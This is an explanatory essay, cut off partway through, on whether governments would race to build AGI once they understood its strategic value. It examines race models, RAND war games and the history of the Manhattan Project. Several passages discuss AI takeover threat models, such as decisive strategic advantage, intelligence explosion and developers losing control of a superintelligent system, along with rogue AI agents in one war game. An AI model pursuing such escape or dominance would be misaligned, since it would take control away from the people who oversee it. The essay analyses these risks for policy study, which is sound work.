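# Would governments speed up AGI development once they grasped its strategic importance?

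## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Since about 2009, some philosophers and AI researchers have argued that governments will speed up AGI development once they understand what it could do for national power. They usually compare this to the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. A stronger version of the claim is that the first states to do this will be those with a defence-oriented technology strategy, which organises research, procurement and industrial policy around military advantage.

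If the claim is right, warning a government about AGI could speed up its development, and forecasts based only on private companies will predict too late an arrival. If it is wrong, governments may learn what AGI could do and still let the companies set the pace, or try to slow them down.

### Terms

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. This is a higher standard than AGI, but writers on security often treat the two as the same. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, uses "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" interchangeably. Since September 2026, US officials have used "super intelligence" even more loosely, to mean AI in general. The philosopher David Chalmers distinguished the levels more carefully in *The Singularity* (2010), using "AI" for a human-level system, "AI+" for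 one above that level, and "AI++" for superintelligence.

The distinction matters because most of the strategic argument depends on the step from AGI to superintelligence. In this step, called an intelligence explosion, an AI that can do AI research designs a better successor, which designs a better one again, and so on. If this does not happen, or happens slowly, the first state to have AGI gains a very large supply of skilled labour but not necessarily the power to dictate terms to everyone else.

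That power is called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for its holder to overpower every rival. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) chapter summary for a reading group, gives his definition as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination.

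A race is a competition in which each side speeds up because it fears the other will finish first. Two governments can both spend heavily on AI without racing, if each would spend the same amount without a rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a formal model of a race between several teams to build the first AI. The model assumes that this AI will be very powerful and transformative, which gives each team a reason to finish first.

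### The four premises

Spelled out, the claim has four parts:

1. A government comes to believe that AGI is attainable and strategically decisive (belief).
2. It responds by wanting AGI first (motive).
3. It has the means to speed up development (means).
4. Its effort does bring AGI sooner than AGI would otherwise have come (effect).

All four premises have to hold for the argument to work. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, would give the conclusion only about 41%. These numbers are illustrative, but a reader can find every premise plausible and still doubt the conclusion.

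Discussions of the subject tend to conflate such steps, as *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, an online essay, points out. The essay separates four theses of its own. One is that the United States would be better off, all things considered, if it raced for a decisive AI than if it followed some other strategy. A forecast that the United States would finish ahead of China does not establish this, since an arms race can leave both sides worse off in absolute terms.

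### The early statements

In 2009 the argument was mainly an objection to regulation. Several authors had called for rules to slow AI research, to allow time to make the machines safe. Opponents replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat any such rules, and some cited the failures of nuclear counter-proliferation. Shulman (2009) discussed this debate in *Arms control and intelligence explosions* and examined where the comparison with nuclear weapons fails.

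Chalmers also considered this question while listing "motivational defeaters", reasons why people who could build superhuman AI might not do so. One was active prevention, by legal, financial or military means. In footnote 14, Chalmers reports discussing this possibility with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy. Their consensus was that the US government would not try to prevent AI, because prevention would only raise the chance that a foreign power built it first. Chalmers added that one might even expect an arms race "once the potential consequences of an intelligence explosion are registered". On this reasoning, superhuman AI would be risky for the United States, but far riskier if China built it.

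This is thin evidence, though people still repeat it. Chalmers does not give the number of participants, and cadets do not make policy. The discussion was also about prevention, and a government can decline to stop AI research without speeding it up. The arms race was Chalmers's own extrapolation, and in the main text he still considered motivational defeaters the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion.

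Shulman and Armstrong (2011) gave a fuller account of the motive. They thought the main threat of an AI arms race was a sharp acceleration in the development of new weapons of every kind, rather than the use of AI in combat. Drones, for example, do not greatly disturb the balance between leading militaries, because a state that lags slightly can still deter with older weapons, including nuclear ones. Faster weapons development would disturb it. With an "AI Manhattan Project", a government could try to have advanced AI to itself, perhaps for only some months, and use it to speed up its own research. If research then ran at twenty times its earlier pace, a six-month lead would be worth ten years of progress at the old rate, leaving a rival generations behind in technology.

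From this Shulman and Armstrong concluded that states would have strong incentives to push AI research forward and to keep the decisive systems under government control, if they distrusted their rivals with such power or wished to exploit it themselves. Their argument also supports restraint, because they thought states had more to gain from controlling AI by treaty than from controlling nuclear weapons, although an AI treaty would be harder to verify.

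Neither text has much on whether a government could do it. Brian Tomasik addressed that in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), which he revised until 2016. He thought it unlikely that powerful militaries would let AI research stay private indefinitely, unless they were very naive. In his view, the US military would at some point confiscate the project from Google or Facebook, if it was not already secretly ahead of them. Tomasik granted that the US government as a whole is slow and incompetent with computers, but he considered the National Security Agency and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, cutting-edge. In the revised text he cited the Manhattan Project, the space race and ARPANET, the military-funded forerunner of the internet, as evidence that the US government has a strong record of breakthroughs "when it really tries".

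Tomasik listed three ways in which private AI might escape state control:

- An intelligence explosion happens before anyone realises what is coming.
- The developers stay underground long enough to avoid detection, which becomes harder as surveillance improves.
- The developers move to a safe-haven country, though other states might prevent this in the way they now suppress terrorism abroad.

He still found it reasonably likely that governments would end up controlling AI development, or at least working closely with Google.

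The inference from three famous successes is weak because Tomasik picked programmes that worked, and a fair test would include the large state programmes that did not. The phrase "really tries" also lets a defender explain any failed programme by saying that the government did not try hard enough. The examples show only that the US government can sometimes organise a very large technical effort.

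Bostrom's book added a trigger for government interest in AI projects. *Nick Bostrom’s curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI* (Carrigan, 2023) reproduces a passage in which Bostrom observes that intelligence agencies do not seem to be looking very hard for promising AI projects. He expects this to change if prestigious scientists come to believe that superintelligence may be "just around the corner", and the agencies would then probably start to monitor the people involved. According to Grace's summary of the chapter, great powers that anticipated an intelligence explosion might also want to take control of the projects. Bostrom was less certain about this than later retellings suggest. A large project would be easy to watch, but a small one designed for secrecy from the start would be hard to trace. Authorities might also miss the danger altogether, for instance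 if firms and academics fought against the view that their research was dangerous.

Later writers have revived the argument, among them the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 forecast a US government AGI project within a few years. Tomasik and Bostrom wrote mostly about who would control AGI, which doesn't settle how fast it would be developed, and later writers have left the same gap. A government that seized a laboratory might speed up its work, or might slow it by losing half the staff to security vetting. Tomasik allowed that governments might impose moratoria on private development once they recognised the problem. The premise about effect gets the least argument of the four. Tomasik says in passing that arms races generally speed up innovation, but does not test this against cases.

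### Four kinds of acceleration

People use "acceleration" for at least four different things that a state can do:

- It can fund or direct frontier development, that is, work on the most capable systems. Shulman and Armstrong's imagined AI Manhattan Project is of this kind.
- It can clear obstacles for private developers, for instance by issuing permits for data centres and power stations more quickly.
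- It can adopt existing AI in its armed forces. MINT Lab's *AI in War and by the Military* mentions translation and logistics among the national-security uses that OpenAI describes for its systems.
- It can deny inputs to rivals, as export controls on advanced chips do.

Governments can bring AGI forward directly by funding its development and removing obstacles. If they try to slow a rival by denying it the means to build AGI, they may widen their lead without making AGI arrive any earlier anywhere.

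Military adoption of AI is the kind most likely to be mistaken for a sign that a government believes in AGI. A navy that buys a language model to translate intercepted messages is buying something that already exists, and its admirals can find the purchase sensible without believing in AGI. The essay *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* compares AI to electricity. Every tank and missile depends on electricity, yet no government ran a Manhattan Project to develop it. Private firms did most of the development, as they did with steel and computing, and the state remained "a mere customer".

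Military adoption of AI can indirectly support AGI development, because military contracts add to a developer's revenue and some of that revenue pays for research. How much this matters depends on the size of the contracts relative to the developer's civilian business. Adoption can also compete with development for the same engineers and chips. Evidence that an army is using more AI therefore doesn't show by itself that AGI development is speeding up.

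The same care applies to totals for AI investment. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, write that the United States, China and others are investing ever more in AI because of its potential to amplify state power. That may well be true of AI in the broad sense, but a total that covers everything from targeting software to chip factories does not show how much of the money is meant for reaching AGI first.

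### What would count for and against each premise

Belief is easiest to establish from what officials do. A budget line, an intelligence tasking or a war plan that makes sense only if AGI is near would be strong evidence of belief, provided that it comes from people with the authority to decide. Speeches are weaker evidence because officials use the vocabulary loosely, and papers by individual officers are weaker still. *Singularity Race* (Hopkins, 2022), a US Army major's master's thesis on artificial superintelligence as a military revolution, suggests that the idea had reached the staff colleges but not that the Army had adopted it. If a government knew the forecasts and still planned for AI as an ordinary tool, that would be evidence against the premise.

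Besides believing that AGI is attainable, the government also has to think that being first is decisive, a point on which specialists disagree. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes papers on whether AGI would overturn the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive capabilities into more hands. If it mainly spread those capabilities, being first would be worth much less. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* accepts that superintelligence could yield a "wonder weapon", but warns that the comparison with nuclear weapons may exaggerate how soon the effects would come.

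The AI researcher Paul Christiano dissented earlier, in a guest contribution to Grace's summary. He argued that new technologies usually spread, and that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought this conceivable but unlikely. The objection is weaker against states than against small groups, because by the same arithmetic a project with a hundred billion dollars would need only a hundredfold jump. The premise also concerns what a government believes, and a government could act on the belief that AGI would be decisive even if that belief were wrong.

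The best evidence for the motive premise would be a record of officials deciding to speed up AGI development because they feared a rival. Heavy spending for another reason, such as economic growth, would not be enough. A government that took AGI seriously and then sought limits on it, or was content to buy it from whoever built it, would be evidence against the premise. There are reasons to expect such cases. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race is attractive if AGI offers a decisive military advantage and states put survival first, but that these same assumptions make it extremely dangerous. According to MINT Lab, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further, regarding the "US–China race to AGI" as largely a narrative promoted in the West that could become self-fulfilling.

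The means premise depends on a government's resources and reach. Sam Altman, whom Tomasik quotes, expected that governments which got serious about superhuman AI would be "likely to out-resource any private company". The premise would be stronger if a state could supply money, chips, electricity or expertise that companies cannot get. It would be weaker if companies already had all they could use, if the leading researchers refused to work for the state, or if one of Tomasik's three escape routes proved real.

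The effect premise is the hardest to test because it compares the actual date of AGI with the date on which companies would have reached it alone, which nobody will observe. A large government programme would not prove that the state had sped up AGI, since it might replace private spending or draw people away from faster projects. Tomasik noted that secrecy would also slow all the competing teams, because they would keep their insights about capability from one another. Investigators can look for a specific shortage that was holding the companies back, and for signs that the state relieved it before the companies could have done so themselves.

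## Does knowing AGI's importance make racing the rational choice?

Game theory is mainly relevant to the premise about motive. If two governments both believe that AGI is attainable and that being first matters a great deal, whether either should speed up depends on what it expects the other to do and what it thinks could go wrong if it raced alone.

### The security dilemma and two simple games

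A state that arms to protect itself can make its neighbours less safe. They arm in reply, and in the end nobody is more secure. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, notes that the dilemma is especially severe when states cannot tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones. With AI, the two are often hard to tell apart. A system that finds flaws in a country's own networks so that engineers can repair them can also find flaws in foreign networks.

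The security dilemma explains how fear spreads. To work out what a state should do about it, theorists use simpler games. In a prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. In a stag hunt, each side prefers restraint if it is confident enough that the other will also hold back. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone.

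An example with invented numbers shows how close the two games are. Each state chooses once, either to restrain itself or to race. The table gives one state's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 3 | 0 |
| **State races** | 4 | 1 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, racing gives a state a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Racing is better either way, so both states race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

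Now suppose that racing alone is dangerous. With probability q, the rival sabotages the lone racer's project or the racer loses control of its own AI, and either outcome is worth −6 to the racer. Its expected payoff is then 4(1 − q) − 6q, or 4 − 10q, which is less than the 3 it would get from mutual restraint once q exceeds 10%. Above that level, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which a state prefers restraint if it is sure its rival will show restraint too, but still prefers to race if its rival races, because 1 is better than 0.

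At q = 20%, racing alone has an expected payoff of 2. If the rival restrains with probability r, the expected payoff is 3r for restraint and 2r + (1 − r), or 1 + r, for racing. Restraint is therefore the better choice if r is above 50%. For other values of q, r must exceed 1/(10q). A state has to be about 83% sure of its rival's restraint at a 12% risk, but only 25% sure at a 40% risk. A modest rise in the perceived danger can therefore make restraint rational, but just above the 10% boundary it still requires a great deal of trust.

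The example is heavily simplified. Governments choose how much to spend, watch one another and change their minds, and they rarely agree on what the payoffs are. They can also try to weaken a rival instead of strengthening themselves. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, hypothesize a competition in which each state builds up its chips, electricity, water, data and skilled staff while trying to degrade the other's, but they have not yet simulated it.

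The least realistic simplification is that only a lone racer faces the risk. An AI that escaped control would also harm a state that held back, and it could escape while both states were racing. If both states suffer the −6 whenever either one races, the boundary stays at 10%, and the confidence needed at q = 20% drops only slightly, to about 44%. Sabotage is different because it spares the state that holds back. If each racer runs its own risk of sabotage, even when both race, holding back becomes the better choice whatever the rival does once q exceeds about 14%. This is why some strategists hope to deter a race by threatening sabotage. Fear of an accident does not have the same effect, because holding back doesn't protect a state from its rival's accident.

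### How competition affects safety

Armstrong and colleagues modeled racing as a matter of degree instead of a choice between racing and restraint. In their model, each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The probability that this AI works as intended equals the winner's safety level. Otherwise, there is a disaster.

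A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A government that expected AGI to give its rival a decisive strategic advantage might see the rival's success in roughly this way.

The maximum, µ, sets how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. If µ is high, a team gains little by cutting precautions. If µ is close to zero, the teams are almost equally capable, and the only equilibrium is for all of them to take no precautions at all. (An equilibrium here is a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing its own choice alone.)

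Armstrong and colleagues calculated the probability of disaster in three cases: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows everyone's. The percentages below come from putting sample values into their formulas.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | µ | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
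| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Two hostile teams that know nothing about their capabilities can be perfectly safe, while the same two teams with full information face a 42% risk. When everyone's capability is public, the leader only has to stay ahead of the second team. Its safety level is the size of its lead divided by the enmity, up to a limit of 1. A leader that is far ahead can take every precaution, but one with a narrow lead has to cut precautions to avoid being overtaken. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, so the danger is greatest when all the teams happen to be weak.

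More teams usually make a disaster more likely, and less enmity makes it less likely. The last row shows an exception that Armstrong and colleagues point out. Public information can be safer than private information if skill counts for little and enmity is low, though it is still no safer than complete ignorance.

They describe the result as an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. In the model, the harmful information is about how capable each team is. Every team already knows that the first AI will be transformative, so there is no unaware government to compare with an aware one. The model therefore does not show that telling governments about AGI is dangerous.

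Awareness could still raise the danger if it led a government to enter the race as an extra team or to see a rival's success as a catastrophe. Either change would usually make a disaster more likely in this model. The model can't be used to tell whether either would speed up AGI, because its teams compete by cutting precautions and its formulas give the risk of disaster, not the time of arrival.

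### RAND's model of the choice to accelerate

Abraham and colleagues modelled governments directly. Two countries each choose between a baseline path to AGI and an accelerated one, which is faster but gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI first. The model has four parameters:

- A is the payoff to the country that gets AGI first.
- B is the payoff to the other country, which adopts AGI later.
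- x is the probability that a country on the baseline path finishes first when its rival accelerates. It is below one half.
- c is the cost that both countries bear if either one accelerates. It covers misuse, loss of control and instability between great powers.

If both countries choose the same path, each has an even chance of finishing first. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance from one half to 1 − x. This is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B) to it, and it pays c. The outcome depends on which is larger:

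- If (0.5 − x)(A − B) > c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate.
- If (0.5 − x)(A − B) < c, mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both stable, and both countries prefer caution.

Abraham and colleagues call the second case a coordination game. Its payoffs are those of a stag hunt.

Suppose A = 100, B = 20 and x = 25%, which are again invented numbers. Two cautious countries then expect 60 each. Accelerating alone adds 0.25 × 80 = 20 to that, minus c. If c is 10, a country that accelerates alone expects 70, so caution will not last. If c is 30, it expects only 50, so it would rather stay cautious as long as its rival does.

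If the rival has already accelerated, however, the same country gets 30 by accelerating and 10 by staying on the baseline path. The rival has already created the shared danger, and one country's caution does nothing to reduce it. Caution is therefore the better choice only if the probability that the rival is also cautious exceeds the gain from accelerating divided by the loss from the shared danger, which here is 20/30, or about 67%.

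Learning that AGI is important can change several of these parameters at once. A briefing about military dominance would widen the gap between A and B, making a prisoner's dilemma more likely, while one about loss of control would raise c, making a stag hunt more likely. A government that heard both would have to weigh them, and the model cannot predict how it would do so.

The model also assumes that both countries see the benefits and risks in the same way. Abraham and colleagues list this among its limitations, and it matters a great deal for a claim about awareness, because one government unconvinced of the risks is enough to start the race. Suppose one government puts c at 30 and its rival puts it at 10. The rival will accelerate whatever the first government does. If the more worried government knows this, its best reply is to accelerate too.

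#### When AGI seems close

A second version of the model runs over many rounds. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and the countries then collect an interim return from the AI they have built so far. Two cautious countries get C each, two accelerating countries get D each, and a country that accelerates alone gets F. If each country settles on one path for good, mutual caution is stable when

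((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

With the earlier numbers and c = 10, the second bracket equals 10. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, caution is stable if it earns slightly more than 1 extra per round compared with accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, caution has to earn more than 10 extra. In a prisoner's dilemma, then, a government that thinks AGI is close has less reason to hold back, because it expects fewer rounds in which to benefit from caution.

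This assumes that caution is more profitable in the meantime. It seems quite possible that faster development brings in more revenue, since companies are already selling the technology. If so, F is larger than C, and mutual caution is stable only if c exceeds the gain from accelerating by a wide enough margin.

Each country can also react to what the other did in earlier rounds. For example, both might stay cautious until one accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently. This threat can keep both cautious if AGI is unlikely in any one round and mutual caution earns more than mutual acceleration (C > D). It works only if each country can detect what the other is doing. In a prisoner's dilemma, a known last round would also undermine the threat. Both countries would accelerate in that round because no retaliation could follow, so neither would have a reason to hold back in the round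 before, and so on back to the first.

The model addresses only the motive premise and provides limited evidence about whether governments would bring AGI forward. Cautious countries in the model still develop AGI, so "cooperation" means safer development rather than a halt. Because p is the same on both paths, acceleration changes which country is likely to be first and how dangerous the result is, but doesn't make AGI arrive sooner. The model also assumes that governments guide their companies' choices, which is doubtful where private firms set their own pace.

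### Is a race self-defeating?

*The Manhattan Trap* assumes the two premises behind a race to superintelligence: that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and put survival first. Katzke and Futerman write about superintelligence rather than AGI because they think a state might gain from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy, which does not require being first. From the two premises, they derive three dangers of racing.

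The first danger is war. For the advantage to be decisive, superintelligence would have to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. A nuclear-armed rival that saw this coming would have reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for a racing state to avoid a serious risk of this:

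- Its rivals do not understand what superintelligence would do. But then they are not racing, and the reason for the project disappears.
- It keeps its progress secret. They consider this unlikely for a project that needs so much energy, construction and staff.
- Its rivals believe they have a good chance of winning. This means a very close race, with no spare time for safety.

Espionage adds a further problem for a country that races. If rivals can steal its research, they keep pace and its lead disappears, but if they cannot, they have a stronger reason to attack.

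The second danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but they argue that the racers' own premise makes it worse and more likely. A system that could overpower the world's militaries would be catastrophic if nobody controlled it. It would also have to improve very quickly to get so far ahead, since a slower rise would give rivals time to catch up or intervene. That speed would leave developers very little time to find out whether their methods of control still worked.

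The third danger is domestic. Whoever controlled such a system would have the same overwhelming advantage over the rest of their own country, so an American project to defend liberal democracy could end up destroying it.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, mutual racing 1, racing alone 2, and being left behind 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to do the same. They therefore think inspections could be "far from perfect" and still be good enough. But the threshold is this low because they set the value of mutual restraint at 10, which is an illustrative number and not an estimate. With the payoffs in the worked example, where mutual restraint is worth 3 and q is 20%, the threshold is 50%.

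Katzke and Futerman's case for inspections draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance usually also reveal military secrets. The problem is smaller when inspectors can easily tell the controlled technology from civilian technology, and when that technology is not yet integrated into the economy and the armed forces. Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general meets neither condition. They think a superintelligence project would meet both because it would need the very largest data centres, though they acknowledge that this could change if developers learned to train such systems across many scattered sites or with much less computing power. A more immediate problem is that companies train their most capable general-purpose models in very large commercial data centres, so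 a building's size alone does not reveal its purpose.

#### "Should not" and "will not"

Even if all of this is right, an example in the paper suggests that informed governments might still race. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States is about to develop superintelligence and thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of the system. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control. Katzke and Futerman say that a state that puts survival first would compare 10% with 20% and go ahead, even though it would be accepting a one-in-ten risk to humanity.

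The United States in this example would hold back only if it thought the chance of a Chinese project was below 10%. Its choice therefore depends on its beliefs about China, which the two premises do not determine. In a stag hunt, mutual racing is as stable as mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman have a good argument that a race is not inevitable and that two governments that trust each other enough should avoid it, but they do not show that governments will reach that level of trust.

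The argument also depends on governments understanding both AGI's strategic importance and its dangers, and they could grasp the first without the second. Believing in AGI's importance is enough to make a government want to race, but to prefer restraint it must also believe in the dangers and think that its rival does. A defence ministry could easily accept that superintelligence would be decisive while trusting its own engineers to keep control of it.

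The danger that AGI would concentrate power domestically is probably the weakest reason to expect restraint. A president or party leader who expected to control the system might not see that concentration as a drawback. An authoritarian government has no liberal democracy to lose, though its leaders might well fear a coup by whoever ran the project.

### What people do in war games

The models assume players who calculate correctly. War games replace them with people, who argue, misjudge one another and run out of time.

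Intelligence Rising began in 2018 as a free-form exercise and became a structured tabletop game in 2019. Participants play states, including China, and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Katzke and Futerman cite it to support their argument about war, because states that were behind in the race regularly ended up in direct military conflict in the game. Without a treaty already in place, these states could see a rival's deployment of very powerful AI as a threat to their existence.

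This evidence comes from the game's three lead facilitators, whom an independent party questioned about games played between September 2020 and July 2024. "Regularly" is their judgement from watching many games, and it does not give a rate of racing or cooperation. The game also gives every player the aim of developing radically transformative AI, so it can suggest what happens once governments are racing, but not whether they would choose to race.

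RAND's exercises, which are two-hour tabletop discussions, leave that choice more open. RAND staff have run hundreds of them with policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*. In RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency*, which describes four runs, the participants play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who advise the US president on security.

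In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on the six times they ran Two Moonshots, the exercise closest to this question. The players first learn from US intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company says it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks for direct government support. The players discuss options their staffs have prepared and recommend a course of action to the president.

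They first had to decide whether to believe the news, both the 12-month schedule and the company's claim, rather than simply taking it as a reason to race. They wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting advantage. When they discussed what was holding American companies back, they often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they suggested giving the laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. These measures fund development or remove obstacles for private developers, and none requires the state to take over a laboratory.

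Players disagreed about how far to go, along lines the RAND model would predict. Those who saw AGI as giving a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or counter China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Predd and colleagues report these patterns in their key takeaways without saying how many players took each side, so the exercise does not show how common racing would be.

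The most surprising of these results is that some players wanted to negotiate an understanding with China even though they had just read that it was accelerating. Abraham and colleagues found that in every game they analysed, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will want to accelerate too. The players may have thought that talks could change China's decision, which is impossible in a game where both sides move once and at the same time. Real governments can negotiate, so the simplest models probably exaggerate the pressure to race by leaving talks out.

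The exercise pushes players towards racing in other ways. In the scenario, their rival has already started, which makes racing the best reply in both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma. A recommendation to accelerate therefore cannot show which game the players thought they were in. The scenario also gives them a reason to believe that money can buy AGI within a year, and because China's decision to race is scripted, nobody has to explain why Beijing would make it.

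The other exercises in the series show how much the scenario matters. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that players facing a cyberattack by rogue AI agents prioritized rapid analysis of AI and cyber threats, more resilient infrastructure, and a response plan made in advance. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), 119 officials, analysts and experts took part in ten runs about the use of AI to cause a pandemic. The resulting proposals included monitoring the spread of dangerous capabilities and stronger biological surveillance. If the groups in the six Two Moonshots runs were about the same size, roughly seventy people took part in them.

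Players who hear about a Chinese AGI programme discuss how to compete with it, and players who hear about rogue agents discuss how to defend against them. Rich Girven, a co-author of the pandemic report, describes the series as practice for future crises, not a forecast. Its results suggest that officials' first response to powerful AI will depend heavily on the event that brings it to their attention. A government that learned of AGI through a rival's crash programme would be under much more pressure to race than one that learned of it through an accident.

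## How quickly did governments respond to earlier strategic technologies?

Models and war games cannot show whether a real government that hears of a decisive technology will act on the news. The history of earlier technologies gives some evidence, mainly about the premises of belief and motive. The cases are easier to compare if the same four events are dated in each:

- **First credible warning**: someone with relevant expertise tells the government, or publishes, what the technology could do.
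- **First serious money**: the state pays for more than meetings and small experiments.
- **Full commitment**: the state decides to build at scale.
- **Working product**: a successful test or flight or, for radar, a chain of stations on watch.

| Case | First credible warning | First serious money | Full commitment | Working product | Warning to commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British radar | February 1935 | December 1935 | August 1937 | 1939 | 2½ years |
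| US atomic bomb | March 1939 | July 1941 | June 1942 | July 1945 | 3¼ years |
| Soviet atomic bomb | Late 1941 | Early 1943 | August 1945 | August 1949 | Almost 4 years |
| German atomic bomb | April 1939 | Autumn 1939 (laboratory scale) | Never | None | – |
| German long-range rocket | About 1930 | 1932 | 1936 | October 1942 | About 6 years |
| British jet engine | Late 1929 | Summer 1939 | February 1941 | May 1941 | 11 years |
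| US satellites | May 1946 | 1955 | February 1958 | January 1958 | Almost 12 years |
| US long-range rocket | January 1920 | 1944 | September 1955 | November 1958 | 35 years |

Several of these dates are judgement calls, especially those for money and commitment. President Franklin Roosevelt, for example, approved the atomic bomb in stages between October 1941 and December 1942, and the table uses the date when he agreed to build plants and brought in the Army. Moving a date by a year would not change the general pattern. Even the American bomb, a famous crash programme, took about as long to go from first warning to full commitment (39 months) as from commitment to the first test (37 months).

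### Why Einstein's letter achieved little

In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons in Berlin and found that its nuclei broke into two roughly equal pieces. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out how much energy this released, and Frisch named the process fission. Physicists soon found that a splitting nucleus also emits neutrons, which might split other nuclei in a chain reaction.

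The US government heard about the military possibilities of nuclear fission within three months of its discovery. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (the Smyth Report), the official account published in 1945, says that George Pegram of Columbia University telephoned the Navy Department in March 1939 and arranged a meeting with the physicist Enrico Fermi. The Navy expressed interest and asked Fermi's group to keep it informed.

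The better-known warning came that summer. Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, helped Albert Einstein write to Roosevelt on 2 August that "extremely powerful bombs" were conceivable and that Germany seemed to be supporting the research. According to the Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter (1939)*, Roosevelt took more than two months to see the economist Alexander Sachs, who was delivering the letter, and was noncommittal until they met again the next morning. He then set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium, which first met on 21 October.

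More than two and a half years after the first warning, the government was still treating the bomb as a minor research topic. The committee's first outlay, in February 1940, was $6,000, of which only about $3,200 had been spent on materials by November. A year later, sixteen approved projects totaled about $300,000, which Smyth compares with the several million dollars already approved for a single radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

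This was a reasonable response to what scientists were telling the government. The letter said that a bomb was conceivable, but that it might be too heavy for an aircraft to carry. Fermi thought in 1939 that there was "little likelihood of an atomic bomb". Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's war research from June 1940, feared that the work would produce power but not a weapon, according to the Nuclear Museum.

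In May 1941 a review by the National Academy of Sciences gave Bush little reason to change his mind. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), a Department of Energy history, explains that the reviewers considered only a bomb that used slow neutrons, in which the uranium might blow itself apart before the reaction had gone far. They expected a bomb eventually, but not before 1945.

Historians disagree about how much Einstein's letter to Roosevelt mattered. Not Even Past, a history site at the University of Texas, credits it with starting the steps that led to the Manhattan Project. Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, doubts that the outcome would have been very different without it. Roosevelt had already heard of fission before the letter, and by early 1941 the committee set up in response to it had concluded that nobody was likely to build a bomb soon. We can't test what would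 have happened without the letter, but the spending figures support Wellerstein's view. The letter led the government to study the question, but for two years the government did little else.

### What the British estimate changed

In March 1940 Frisch, by then in Britain, and another refugee physicist, Rudolf Peierls, estimated that a bomb would need about one pound of pure uranium-235, assuming a reaction driven by fast neutrons. Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that splits most readily, and it makes up about 0.7% of the natural metal. They wrote in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* (Frisch and Peierls, 1940) that separating enough of it would take several months in the most favourable circumstances.

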